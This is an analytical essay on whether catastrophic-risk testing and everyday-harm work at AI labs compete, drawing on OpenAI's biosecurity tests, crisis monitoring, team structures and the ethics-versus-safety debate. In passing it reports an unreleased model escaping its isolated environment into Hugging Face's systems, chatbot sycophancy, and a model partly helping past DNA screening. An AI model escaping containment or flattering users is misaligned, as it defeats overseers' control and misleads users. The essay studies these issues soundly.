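# Catastrophic-risk evaluation and everyday harm mitigation at AI labs: do they compete or complement each other?

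## What are the two kinds of safety work, and who does them?

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, employ people to find out what harm a model could do and to prevent it. Some do catastrophic-risk evaluation, which means testing whether a model could contribute to mass harm, chiefly through biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, or by acting autonomously against human control. Others work on everyday harm, meaning harm to individual users or third parties in ordinary use. Examples include a chatbot feeding a user's delusions, people using an image generator to harass a classmate, and a model treating job applicants differently by race. Both kinds of work need skilled staff, computing power and some of the limited time before a launch. People disagree about whether they compete for these resources or help each other.

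The dispute is partly between two communities of researchers and advocates. The AI ethics community focuses on present harms, fairness, accountability and power, while the AI safety community focuses on controlling advanced AI and preventing catastrophe. These names can be misleading because "safety" inside a lab usually covers both concerns.

Two routines at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show how different the work can be. In the autumn of 2026, outside biologists spent less than three weeks checking, among other things, whether an unreleased model would help someone get dangerous DNA past the companies that make DNA to order. Automated systems scan live ChatGPT conversations all year for signs that a user might hurt themselves or someone else.

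### A biological-weapons test before release

The biologists work for SecureBio, an organisation that assesses the risk of biological misuse of AI. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), they got access to the model on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received revised versions of the model on 6 November and delivered a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. In this third-party evaluation, or testing by outsiders, OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose the methods.

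Developers give a model like this two layers of protection. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that check what passes between user and model and block anything they classify as hazardous. OpenAI gave SecureBio one version with the biological classifiers switched off, another with neither layer, and several with both layers in place. Testing without the protections shows what the model can do, while testing with them shows what a member of the public could get out of it.

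SecureBio tested the model's knowledge with exam-like question sets. The version without classifiers scored about 61% on a practical virology set, compared with 21.6% for human experts. This score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures what the model knows rather than how much help a user would get. SecureBio also gave the model tasks to carry out, such as getting a genetic sequence past the screening software that DNA manufacturers use. The version without classifiers scored 69.8% on that task, slightly below its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

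The most important finding was that, with classifiers off, the new model refused 2.1% of requests in the screening test, while earlier models had refused all of them. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio pointed out that this help could also apply to the dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full protections had blocked every request throughout, so the fault was in a backup layer. That layer matters because attackers may trick a classifier, and OpenAI may switch classifiers off for trusted customers.

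This is a very clear example of a test changing a product, but it is weaker evidence about the danger. A high score on a virology test doesn't establish that a novice with a chatbot could produce a pathogen, which also takes practical skill and equipment.

OpenAI also runs its own biological tests. This is first-party evaluation, in which a developer tests its own model. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one test in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model could not have memorised them.

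What a lab does with such results depends on its frontier safety framework: its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features that these documents share. Among them are a timetable for testing and conditions under which the lab would halt development. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, which the company has been rewriting since the summer, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It has two main levels. For biology, in the words of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "High" concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen and "Critical" an expert pursuing a new one. (A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing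 its tests and safeguards.)

At OpenAI, staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on whether the safeguards work, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the leadership on release. Crossing a threshold can change how the company handles a model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. By then, according to the system card, OpenAI had encrypted the stored copies of the model, extended monitoring to all internal work in which the model used tools, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules.

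### A search of live conversations for users in crisis

Work on everyday harm starts before the search does, during training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers refine how it answers, largely by training it on human feedback, which adjusts it towards answers that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate highly. This makes chatbots polite and useful, but it can also make them sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter users instead of telling them what is true or good for them. Sycophancy can arise because people tend to give high ratings to answers that please them.

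OpenAI tests for some of these problems before release. The GPT-6 Astra card describes evaluations in which a simulated user has a long conversation with the model involving mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance, and adapts to the model's answers. Graders measure the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Older tests judged only the last reply, so they could miss failures earlier in the conversation. The test cases are based on situations that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rate doesn't estimate how often real users encounter such failures. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on all three topics.

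The search itself begins once people are using the model. OpenAI described the steps in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026):

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of blocked material, flag a conversation or an account.
2. Trained reviewers look at the flagged passage together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss it, find a breach of the rules or pass it on.
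3. For the cases they pass on, investigators judge the overall risk by set criteria, with mental-health and behavioural experts helping on difficult ones.
4. OpenAI acts. It bans people who use ChatGPT to plan violence and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. If a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's shows signs of acute distress, it may alert the parent.

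An adult who is a danger only to themselves gets help mainly from the model, which gives crisis contacts and encourages the person to reach out to someone they trust. In April 2026 OpenAI was also preparing to let adults name a contact for it to notify. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a faster mechanism, a router that sends the parts of a conversation showing acute distress to a better-suited model with no human involved. OpenAI drew on advice from a network of more than 250 specialists in fields such as psychology and paediatrics.

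Measuring how well the search works is much harder than scoring a model on a virology exam, because nobody has a full list of the dangerous cases to check against. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to measure them by, as Rijo observed in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The referrals could cover most of the dangerous cases or a small fraction of them. Outsiders can look for misses, and in October 2026 Chakarian wrote about a report of one in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

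The type of harm distinguishes catastrophic-risk evaluation from everyday harm mitigation better than timing or technique does. The two don't divide neatly into work done before release and work done after it, as the simulated conversations and the search for would-be weapon makers among existing users show. They can also share methods. OpenAI's usage rules forbid both weapons development and harassment, and the company enforces both bans through the same process of automated flagging and human review.

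Some harms can fall under either kind of work. Harmful manipulation, for example, is a model's capacity to change people's beliefs or behaviour against their interests. Some frameworks treat it as a severe risk, focusing on elections or whole populations, but a chatbot that talks one lonely person out of seeing a doctor uses the same capacity.

### How a lab divides the work

In late 2023 OpenAI had three safety teams, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. Their work was divided by time as much as by type of harm. Safety Systems dealt with current models, Preparedness with the dangerous capabilities of the next ones, and Superalignment with the control of AI far more capable than people.

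*An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which the company published in February 2025, gives more detail. The preparedness team identifies and forecasts catastrophic risks. Safety and alignment research teams work to make models reliable and get them to follow human intent. Platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against abusers and report what they learn to the other teams. The Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the board, which can delay a release, oversee these teams.

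OpenAI's teams don't divide along the line between catastrophic and everyday harm. In that document, OpenAI made a similar distinction between "frontier" and "non-frontier" risks, but it listed all the teams under frontier risk, including platform safety, whose policies also cover harassment and scams. The structure had also changed by December 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the head of preparedness would sit inside Safety Systems, the group once responsible for current models. This makes it hard to measure a lab's priorities by counting the members of each team.

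The February 2025 list omits the job of deciding how a model should talk to people, including how warm it should be, when it should contradict a user, and what it should do when a user says they plan to stop taking medication. Labs call this work model behaviour, and whoever does it is also responsible for addressing sycophancy. OpenAI publishes its principles for model behaviour in the Model Spec, and developers apply them largely through training on human feedback. The work is close to product design because the choices that make a model safe to confide in also affect how much people enjoy using it.

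OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is organised by stages in a model's life instead of by team. It responds to an incident in July, when an unreleased research model broke out of its isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the new arrangements in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. After a safety review, employees use the model in their real work, where it can reach company messages and source code. Public release brings more tests, including third-party tests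 for the most capable models.

After release, AI agents and human reviewers search across accounts for people who misuse the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons or who try to copy it, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. 日本時事新聞 does not list users in crisis among the targets, as expected in a document about frontier risk. But the process for finding those users is similar. Software narrows down which accounts to review, people investigate them, and the company acts on them.

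OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, names four outside organisations, including METR, whose staff will do part of this work on site by examining the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models.

### Work that fits neither description

A good deal of safety work belongs to neither category. The largest example is probably the work against child sexual abuse material. OpenAI filters it out of training data, compares uploads with the digital fingerprints of known images, and reports offenders. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. In November the company released a detection tool for others to use, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Work against fraud and covert political influence campaigns also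 fits neither category.

These harms fall on individual victims, so they are not catastrophic in the sense used here. But they come from people who intend to commit crimes, while a flattering or careless chatbot can hurt someone even when nobody means any harm. The work of preventing them also has a separate history in social media companies' moderation departments, and American law requires companies to report the child abuse they find. A lab could greatly expand this work without doing more to help a user with delusions.

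### Four possible answers

Catastrophic-risk evaluation may crowd out work on everyday harm, meaning that it causes labs to put less effort into that work than they otherwise would. A lab that has promised to test every new model for biological and cyber dangers might give its best engineers and the last weeks before launch to those tests, and leave the simulated conversations with distressed users to whoever has time.

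The opposite is possible too. Everyday harms bring grieving families, lawsuits and newspaper stories, whereas a catastrophe that has not happened brings none. A lab under this pressure might move people from testing models for weapons risks to building parental controls.

The two kinds of work may instead complement each other, each making the other easier or more effective. A monitoring system built to detect someone planning an attack needs few changes to detect someone planning suicide, and a model trained to resist trickery should be harder to trick on either subject.

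The remaining possibility is that the rivalry matters little, because commercial pressure limits both kinds of work. If a competitor's launch cuts the testing period from a month to a week, virologists and psychologists both lose three weeks. More than one of these answers could be true, at different labs or at the same lab in different years.

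## What do the AI ethics and AI safety communities disagree about?

Many people in the AI ethics community believe that alarm about catastrophe takes money and attention away from the harms AI already causes, while some in the AI safety community complain that work on ordinary product problems is called "safety" and uses up support meant for preventing catastrophe. Both sides argue mostly about public debate and research funding, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply inside a lab.

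### Separate origins

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. Bostrom argued that the result could be so good or so bad that researchers should work on controlling such machines before anyone builds one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then described five problems that engineers could work on, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and how to supervise systems whose work people can't fully check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means, also heavily influenced the field. It treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority.

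AI ethics researchers began by studying systems already in use, drawing on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. In *Gender Shades* (2018), for instance, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

The two traditions also explain failures differently. Suppose a hiring model ranks women below equally qualified men. A safety researcher would probably look for a fault in the objective the developers gave the model. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask why the employer's past decisions served as the standard, and whether an applicant could appeal.

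Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, thinks the two communities differ in their priorities and, more fundamentally, in their views of how anyone can know what an AI system is like. Safety researchers tend to be functionalists, who judge a system by what it does and therefore trust tests that score its outputs. Ethics researchers tend to be constructivists, who think nobody can understand a system apart from the people and institutions that build and use it. A functionalist would find SecureBio's virology scores informative on their own, while a constructivist would want to know who is asking the questions and what else that person has access to. Johnson offers this as one of several ways to look at the disagreement, and warns against assuming that either camp is less ethical than the other.

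### The paper, the letters and the editorial

The best-known text on the ethics side is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues wrote in late 2020 and published in 2021. They argued that ever-larger language models use a lot of energy and absorb the prejudices of the web pages they learn from, and that readers would mistake the models' fluent text for understanding. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team at the time, and Fortune (2023) reported that the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire her. Google said she had resigned.

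The paper later became a reference point in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, but the departure arose from a conflict between an ethics researcher and an employer, in which catastrophic-risk work played no visible part. The episode is stronger evidence that commercial pressure affects how labs treat people who study everyday harm than that catastrophic-risk work crowds out their research.

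The quarrel between the communities became front-page news in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories named both everyday and catastrophic harms. They asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. They wanted legal liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and labels to distinguish synthetic content from real content. Their first footnote listed both the Stochastic Parrots paper and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

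Bender and her co-authors did not want their paper used this way. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, co-author Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, objected that the letter relied on questionable assumptions and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. She called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". According to Fortune, Bender thought the letter added to the hype about AI while claiming to warn of its dangers. In a joint statement, she and her co-authors blamed present harms on the people and companies deploying automated systems, and asked for rules on transparency and accountability.

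Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another of the cited researchers, had a complaint that doesn't fit neatly into either camp. Her research was about how present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to do so. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the critics that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

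The next public statement was much narrower. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a single sentence. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the previous statement, it did not mention propaganda or jobs. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), however, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments and industry also had to deal with immediate risks such as misinformation.

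Earlier that month, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had already urged people to recognise science fiction presented as science and to concentrate on today's problems. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) was published on the website fast.ai in reply to the extinction statement. It argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once, and that if they didn't, they needed to explain why extinction was as urgent as a war already under way. But a danger that is years off can still be urgent if it needs years of preparation. Hendrycks had made roughly this point by recalling how little attention the public paid to pandemics before COVID-19.

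In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise its two main objections to doomsday talk. The first is that it makes AI look so powerful that countries race to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what the rules should be. Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, and Connelly replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) that such critics wanted to push the question of existential risk aside or into the distant future.

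### The distraction argument

In its simplest form, the argument goes like this:

1. The money, skilled people and attention available for reducing harm from AI are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe, and the work that follows from it, draws on the same supply.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they would have got otherwise.

The conclusion follows only if the supply of money and attention stays about the same. If warnings of extinction bring in new donors, ministers and researchers, work on present harms could get a smaller share of the total but still more than before.

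People who make this argument usually focus on attention. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that the dramatic idea of an existential threat draws attention away from things that matter now. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists accuse industry leaders of monopolising the global conversation. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that companies and politicians have a motive for talking about distant dangers. Companies can present themselves as responsible and face less pressure over what their products are already doing, and politicians can hide their own failures. Gebru has similarly pointed out that some of the people warning about AI are also investing heavily in it.

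Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into four claims about talk of existential risk, by which they mean the risk of human extinction. The claims are that such talk raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. They doubt all four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused the boom and the boom caused the worry about existential risk. Executives dominated policy in other industries too, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down.

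Some companies and politicians have acted on AI's current harms. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

These examples are good evidence that present harms stayed on the agenda, but weaker evidence that they got as much effort as they would have without warnings of extinction, which is what the argument is about. Google's response to a public embarrassment doesn't show how many people had tested the image generator before launch, or what else they had been asked to test. Newsom's veto shows that concern about catastrophe lost one political fight, in a year when it was also getting a lot of attention. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the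 Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

The paper does make a concession that matters for labs. Some measures help with only one kind of risk, so choosing between them involves a real trade-off. A developer who worries about bias may want to spend money cleaning prejudice out of the training data, while a colleague who worries about extinction may think this useless. Most of the published argument is about newspapers and parliaments, where attention can expand. A team with a fixed budget and a launch date is a much better case for the distraction argument than anything in the *Nature* editorial. (Researchers have also tested by experiment whether warnings of catastrophe change what the public worries about.)

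Others reply that the same work can reduce both kinds of harm. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article for TIME, Brauner and Chan argued that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written for Noema by sceptics about superintelligence, argued that a focus on present concerns would also counter longer-term dangers, and gave the example of a flawed, not very intelligent system inside a nuclear weapons programme. This is true of only some work. Better control over what a model does would help with almost every kind of harm, but testing whether a model can get a sequence past DNA screening doesn't help a user with delusions.

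### The complaint from the AI safety side

The reverse of the distraction argument is that work on everyday harms can divert resources from research on catastrophic risk. A company has reason to stop a chatbot from insulting customers or writing pornography for them, because these failures cost it sales. It has much less reason to study how people might lose control of a system that nobody has built yet, so that research depends more on charitable funding and on researchers who think it important. If both are called AI safety, money and talent meant for the neglected research can go to work the company would have done anyway.

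Research on extinction risk can turn into product testing without anyone acting in bad faith. A researcher who worries about superintelligence can't experiment on one, so they test a current model instead. The experiment becomes a standard evaluation, which is then used to check whether a product is ready to release. The researcher may still describe it as work on extinction. Some critics compare this to a charity that sets out to prevent a future disaster with self-driving cars and spends its money making today's cars more reliable. That would save lives, but it would also put more of the cars on the road sooner.

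By this standard, much catastrophic-risk evaluation would count as product safety. Testing a model for weapons knowledge before launch protects the public from a model that exists now, and the company has legal and commercial reasons to do it. So these critics' distinction doesn't quite match the one between catastrophic and everyday harm. They are mainly defending research on AI that people can't control, and they can see both this kind of testing and everyday harm mitigation as competitors.

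A related worry is about the reputation of safety work. Chatbots often use much the same words to refuse requests for erotica and requests for instructions on making a plague. A user who finds the refusal of erotica silly may decide that "safety" means corporate censorship and ignore safety researchers' warnings about plagues. Employees can become similarly cynical if their managers treat every embarrassing output from a minor model as an emergency. Some in the AI safety community began calling their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism", partly as a joke and partly because companies would not want to use the name for their branding.

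Some safety advocates are also accused of deliberately blurring the two subjects to win political allies or influence inside a lab. Swoboda and colleagues cite the provisions on bias, fraud and job losses in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as evidence that talk of extinction had not displaced attention to present harms. Some on the safety side saw the same provisions as evidence that present harms had taken over a document that should have been about catastrophe.

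The complaint makes some economic sense, since a donor gets little for money that replaces what a company would have spent. But the people who write a chatbot's rules on sexual content are mostly not the people who study loss of control, so the two kinds of work can share a name without sharing staff. Each has also borrowed from the other. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop training on human feedback, which companies now use to make chatbots polite. The ban on erotica may have been useful even to people who find it silly, because users quickly got around it and so showed how weak the same kind of safeguard would be against someone asking about weapons. And "safety" meant protection from ordinary injury long before anyone used it for protection from extinction, so it isn't clear who borrowed the word.

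The evidence for dilution is mostly anecdotal. People complain about it more in forum posts and comments than in papers, so it is hard to tell how many share this view or how much money they think has been misdirected.

Roytburg and Miller describe a different objection to AI ethics, which they call the scoping argument. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too general to turn into a change in how they train a model. If they're right, a lab with plenty of money and time might still neglect some everyday harms because nobody has told its engineers what to do about them.

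### Attempts at reconciliation

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division into two camps a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between them. For example, how a government regulates today's systems will affect what it can do about more powerful ones.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, 2020) argues that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine several separate questions. People can differ over whether to study current or more advanced AI, whether to care about immediate or distant effects, how much speculation to accept, and whether to concentrate on extreme outcomes. An answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the others. OpenAI's biological tests concern an extreme outcome from a model that was days from release. A small push towards flattery in the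 chatbots that a billion people use isn't extreme for most of them, but its effects on how people think could take decades to show.

This makes the dispute easier to resolve, because people who disagree about superintelligence may still agree on what to test next month. It did not prevent the events of 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the pause letter, and Prunkl later joined Swoboda and Uuk in examining the distraction argument. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body, is a newer attempt to bring the two communities together.

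### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller studied which AI safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 key terms from the two fields, then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They called a paper "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all its key terms came from that field's list, and mixed otherwise. They classified each author by the same rule, using the key terms from all of the author's papers. Then, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they linked those who had written together.

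The study found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. If pure safety and pure ethics authors had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 50%, so these authors do tend to work within their own camp. However, the 83.1% leaves out mixed authors, who made up 51% of the network. It is consistent with the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if it excludes links to mixed authors. The network therefore has two fairly closed groups and a larger group in between.

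The size of that middle group is uncertain too, because an author counts as mixed after using just one key term from the other list. The lists also overlap in meaning, with "AI transparency" on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list. Some of these authors probably work in both fields, while others just happened to use a term from the other list.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the camps is fragile. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging links to 5% of papers. Their detailed results are about authors instead, and the best-connected 5% lay on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the camps. When they reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore seems to come from a pattern found in many networks, where a few well-connected people lie on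 most of the shortest chains.

The share of author pairs linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps is better evidence of a gap. It was 16.9% for a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But it was only 15.0% for two ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. The study also leaves out preprints, company reports and blog posts, where the safety community publishes much of its work, and a co-authorship network can't show who reads whom.

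Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what researchers write about the other field. Their 1,775 ethics papers were the complete proceedings of two conferences since 2018. No equivalent conferences exist for safety, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from 35 labs and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The two scores together gave four modes of engagement:

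| Mode | Engages with the other field's positions? | Combines the two fields' concerns? | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little or not at all | Little or not at all | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Little or not at all | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes, to reject them | Little or not at all | 32 |

Of the papers that the model could read in full, 95.4% did not engage with the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to coexist or build bridges. One possible reason is that ethics researchers have the distraction argument to make against safety work, while the corresponding complaint from safety researchers rarely appears in papers. Only 26 ethics papers were confrontational, though, so the comparison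 rests on small numbers.

The 95.4% figure is weak evidence of hostility between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. The same category includes a paper about noisy sensor data whose author had no reason to mention racial injustice. Some papers were probably also misclassified. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves, including 100 of the disengaged ones, and at first agreed with the model only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgments, so the higher figures don't measure independent agreement.

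Of the 163 papers that did not ignore the other field, about three-quarters, in ethics and safety alike, dealt with what it takes to support a claim that a system is safe. This is a promising subject for cooperation because a lab needs the answer whether it is testing a model's knowledge of virology or its tendency to flatter users.

Neither study shows that one kind of work crowds out the other. Dentists and cardiologists rarely write papers together either, but that isn't evidence that cardiology takes money from dentistry. Testing for crowding out requires an estimate of how much work on everyday harm there would have been with less work on catastrophe, which co-authorship data don't provide. Separation could even reduce competition for staff, because hiring a loss-of-control specialist who would never have worked on fairness takes nobody away from fairness research. The two groups can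 still compete for the same donor's money without ever having met. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, but say it may be one of the main causes of confrontation.

Safety and ethics researchers are more likely to waste effort if they don't read each other's work. They may invent the same method twice or miss a problem that both could have helped solve. They would then lose the benefits of complementing each other, even if neither kind of work takes anything from the other.

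## How could anyone tell whether one kind of work crowds out the other?

Nobody can observe how much work a lab would have done on everyday harms if it had tested less for catastrophic risks. The available evidence includes staff numbers, launch dates and published tests, each of which can change for several reasons.

### Fixed and growing budgets

Each post a lab adds to weapons testing has to come from other safety work if the lab's safety budget is fixed, but may take nothing from that work if the budget grows whenever concern about either catastrophic risks or everyday harms grows.

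Most labs are probably somewhere in between. Let g be the total number of safety posts a lab adds for each new post in weapons testing, and assume the everyday-harm team absorbs any difference. Adding 20 weapons testers then changes the everyday-harm team by 20 × (g − 1) people. At g = 0 the team loses 20 people, at g = 0.5 it loses 10, and at g = 1 it stays the same. g can also be above 1, since an alarming test result might persuade a board to raise the whole safety budget. At g = 1.5 the everyday-harm team would gain 10 people. The distraction argument depends on g being low.

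A lab's g depends partly on who pays for each kind of work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that sells access to its AI model to competing businesses. A travel agency, for example, loses money if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, so it will pay the lab for a safer model. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks. If customers pay for fixing everyday errors and the money for weapons testing comes from somewhere else, g could be close to 1. But customers will only pay to fix harms they notice, and a travel agency loses nothing when someone at home becomes deluded after weeks of talking to a consumer chatbot.

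*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that catastrophic risks are the more neglected kind, and that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. It proposes making labs insure against catastrophe, which would give them a separate financial reason to work on preventing it.

### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a lab has 400 product staff and 100 safety staff, of whom 30 test for weapons risks, 40 work on everyday harm and 30 do other safety work. The lab then adds 20 people to weapons testing. It could transfer them from the everyday-harm team, hire them, or hire them while doubling its product staff to 800.

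| | Weapons testing | Everyday harm | All safety staff | Everyday-harm share | Product staff per everyday-harm worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 40 | 100 | 40% | 10 |
| Transfer | 50 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| New hiring | 50 | 40 | 120 | 33% | 10 |
| New hiring, product staff doubles | 50 | 40 | 120 | 33% | 20 |

With new hiring, the everyday-harm team's share of the safety staff falls from 40% to 33%, although nobody has left the team. A critic who saw only the percentages might conclude that weapons testing had taken its staff. When the product staff also doubles, each member of the team has twice as many product developers to keep up with, just as in the transfer. But here the cause is the growth in product staff, so cancelling the weapons tests wouldn't necessarily help.

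Even the full table can't prove crowding out, because it doesn't show what the lab would otherwise have done. Perhaps the lab was about to hire 10 people to work on everyday harm and gave those posts to weapons testing instead. The everyday-harm team would then be 10 people smaller than it would have been. Or perhaps the lab had already decided to cut half the everyday-harm team, and the transfer saved those people's jobs without changing how much everyday-harm work got done.

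The FBI made a similar transfer after the attacks of September 2001. In May 2002 its director formally moved more than 500 field agents from traditional crime to terrorism, according to a 2005 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Reprioritization Efforts*. Fox News' *FBI Criminal Cases Down by Half* reports the audit's finding that the FBI had 2,200 fewer field agents on criminal matters in 2004 than in 2000, and that the number of criminal investigations it opened fell from 62,782 to 34,451.

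The auditors had much better data than outsiders have about AI labs, including records of how agents spent their time and survey answers from 1,265 state and local police agencies. They could show that effort had shifted, but the effect on crime enforcement was harder to establish. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found the data inconclusive. Similarly, evidence that an everyday-harm team had shrunk wouldn't show how many more users were harmed.

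### What the teams could compete for

Virologists and clinical psychologists can't do each other's jobs, so the two teams are more likely to compete for engineers who could build classifiers and testing software for either team, and for the new posts the lab approves.

Teams can also compete for computing power, since a chip can do only one job at a time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among safety research, making models more capable, and serving customers. The model treats safety research as a single item, so it can't show whether one safety team takes computing power from another, but it does make clear that a safety team could get more from the other two uses.

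Two teams can test copies of the same model on the same day, so a shared launch date doesn't necessarily make them compete for testing time. But if one team finds a problem late, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, it can disrupt the other's work. If developers then change the model to fix a weapons risk, the mental-health team's results may no longer apply, and the team must either repeat its tests or rely on old results.

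Executives' attention is harder to expand than a budget, because hiring more staff doesn't give a chief executive more hours. How a lab defines "safety" can also affect which proposals reach them. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to definitions that restrict the field entirely or mainly to catastrophe. Under such a definition, a proposal about users' emotional dependence might never get onto the safety committee's agenda. Surveys of the public can't settle whether this happens because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, evidence about individuals' concerns doesn't show how institutions set their agendas or spend their money.

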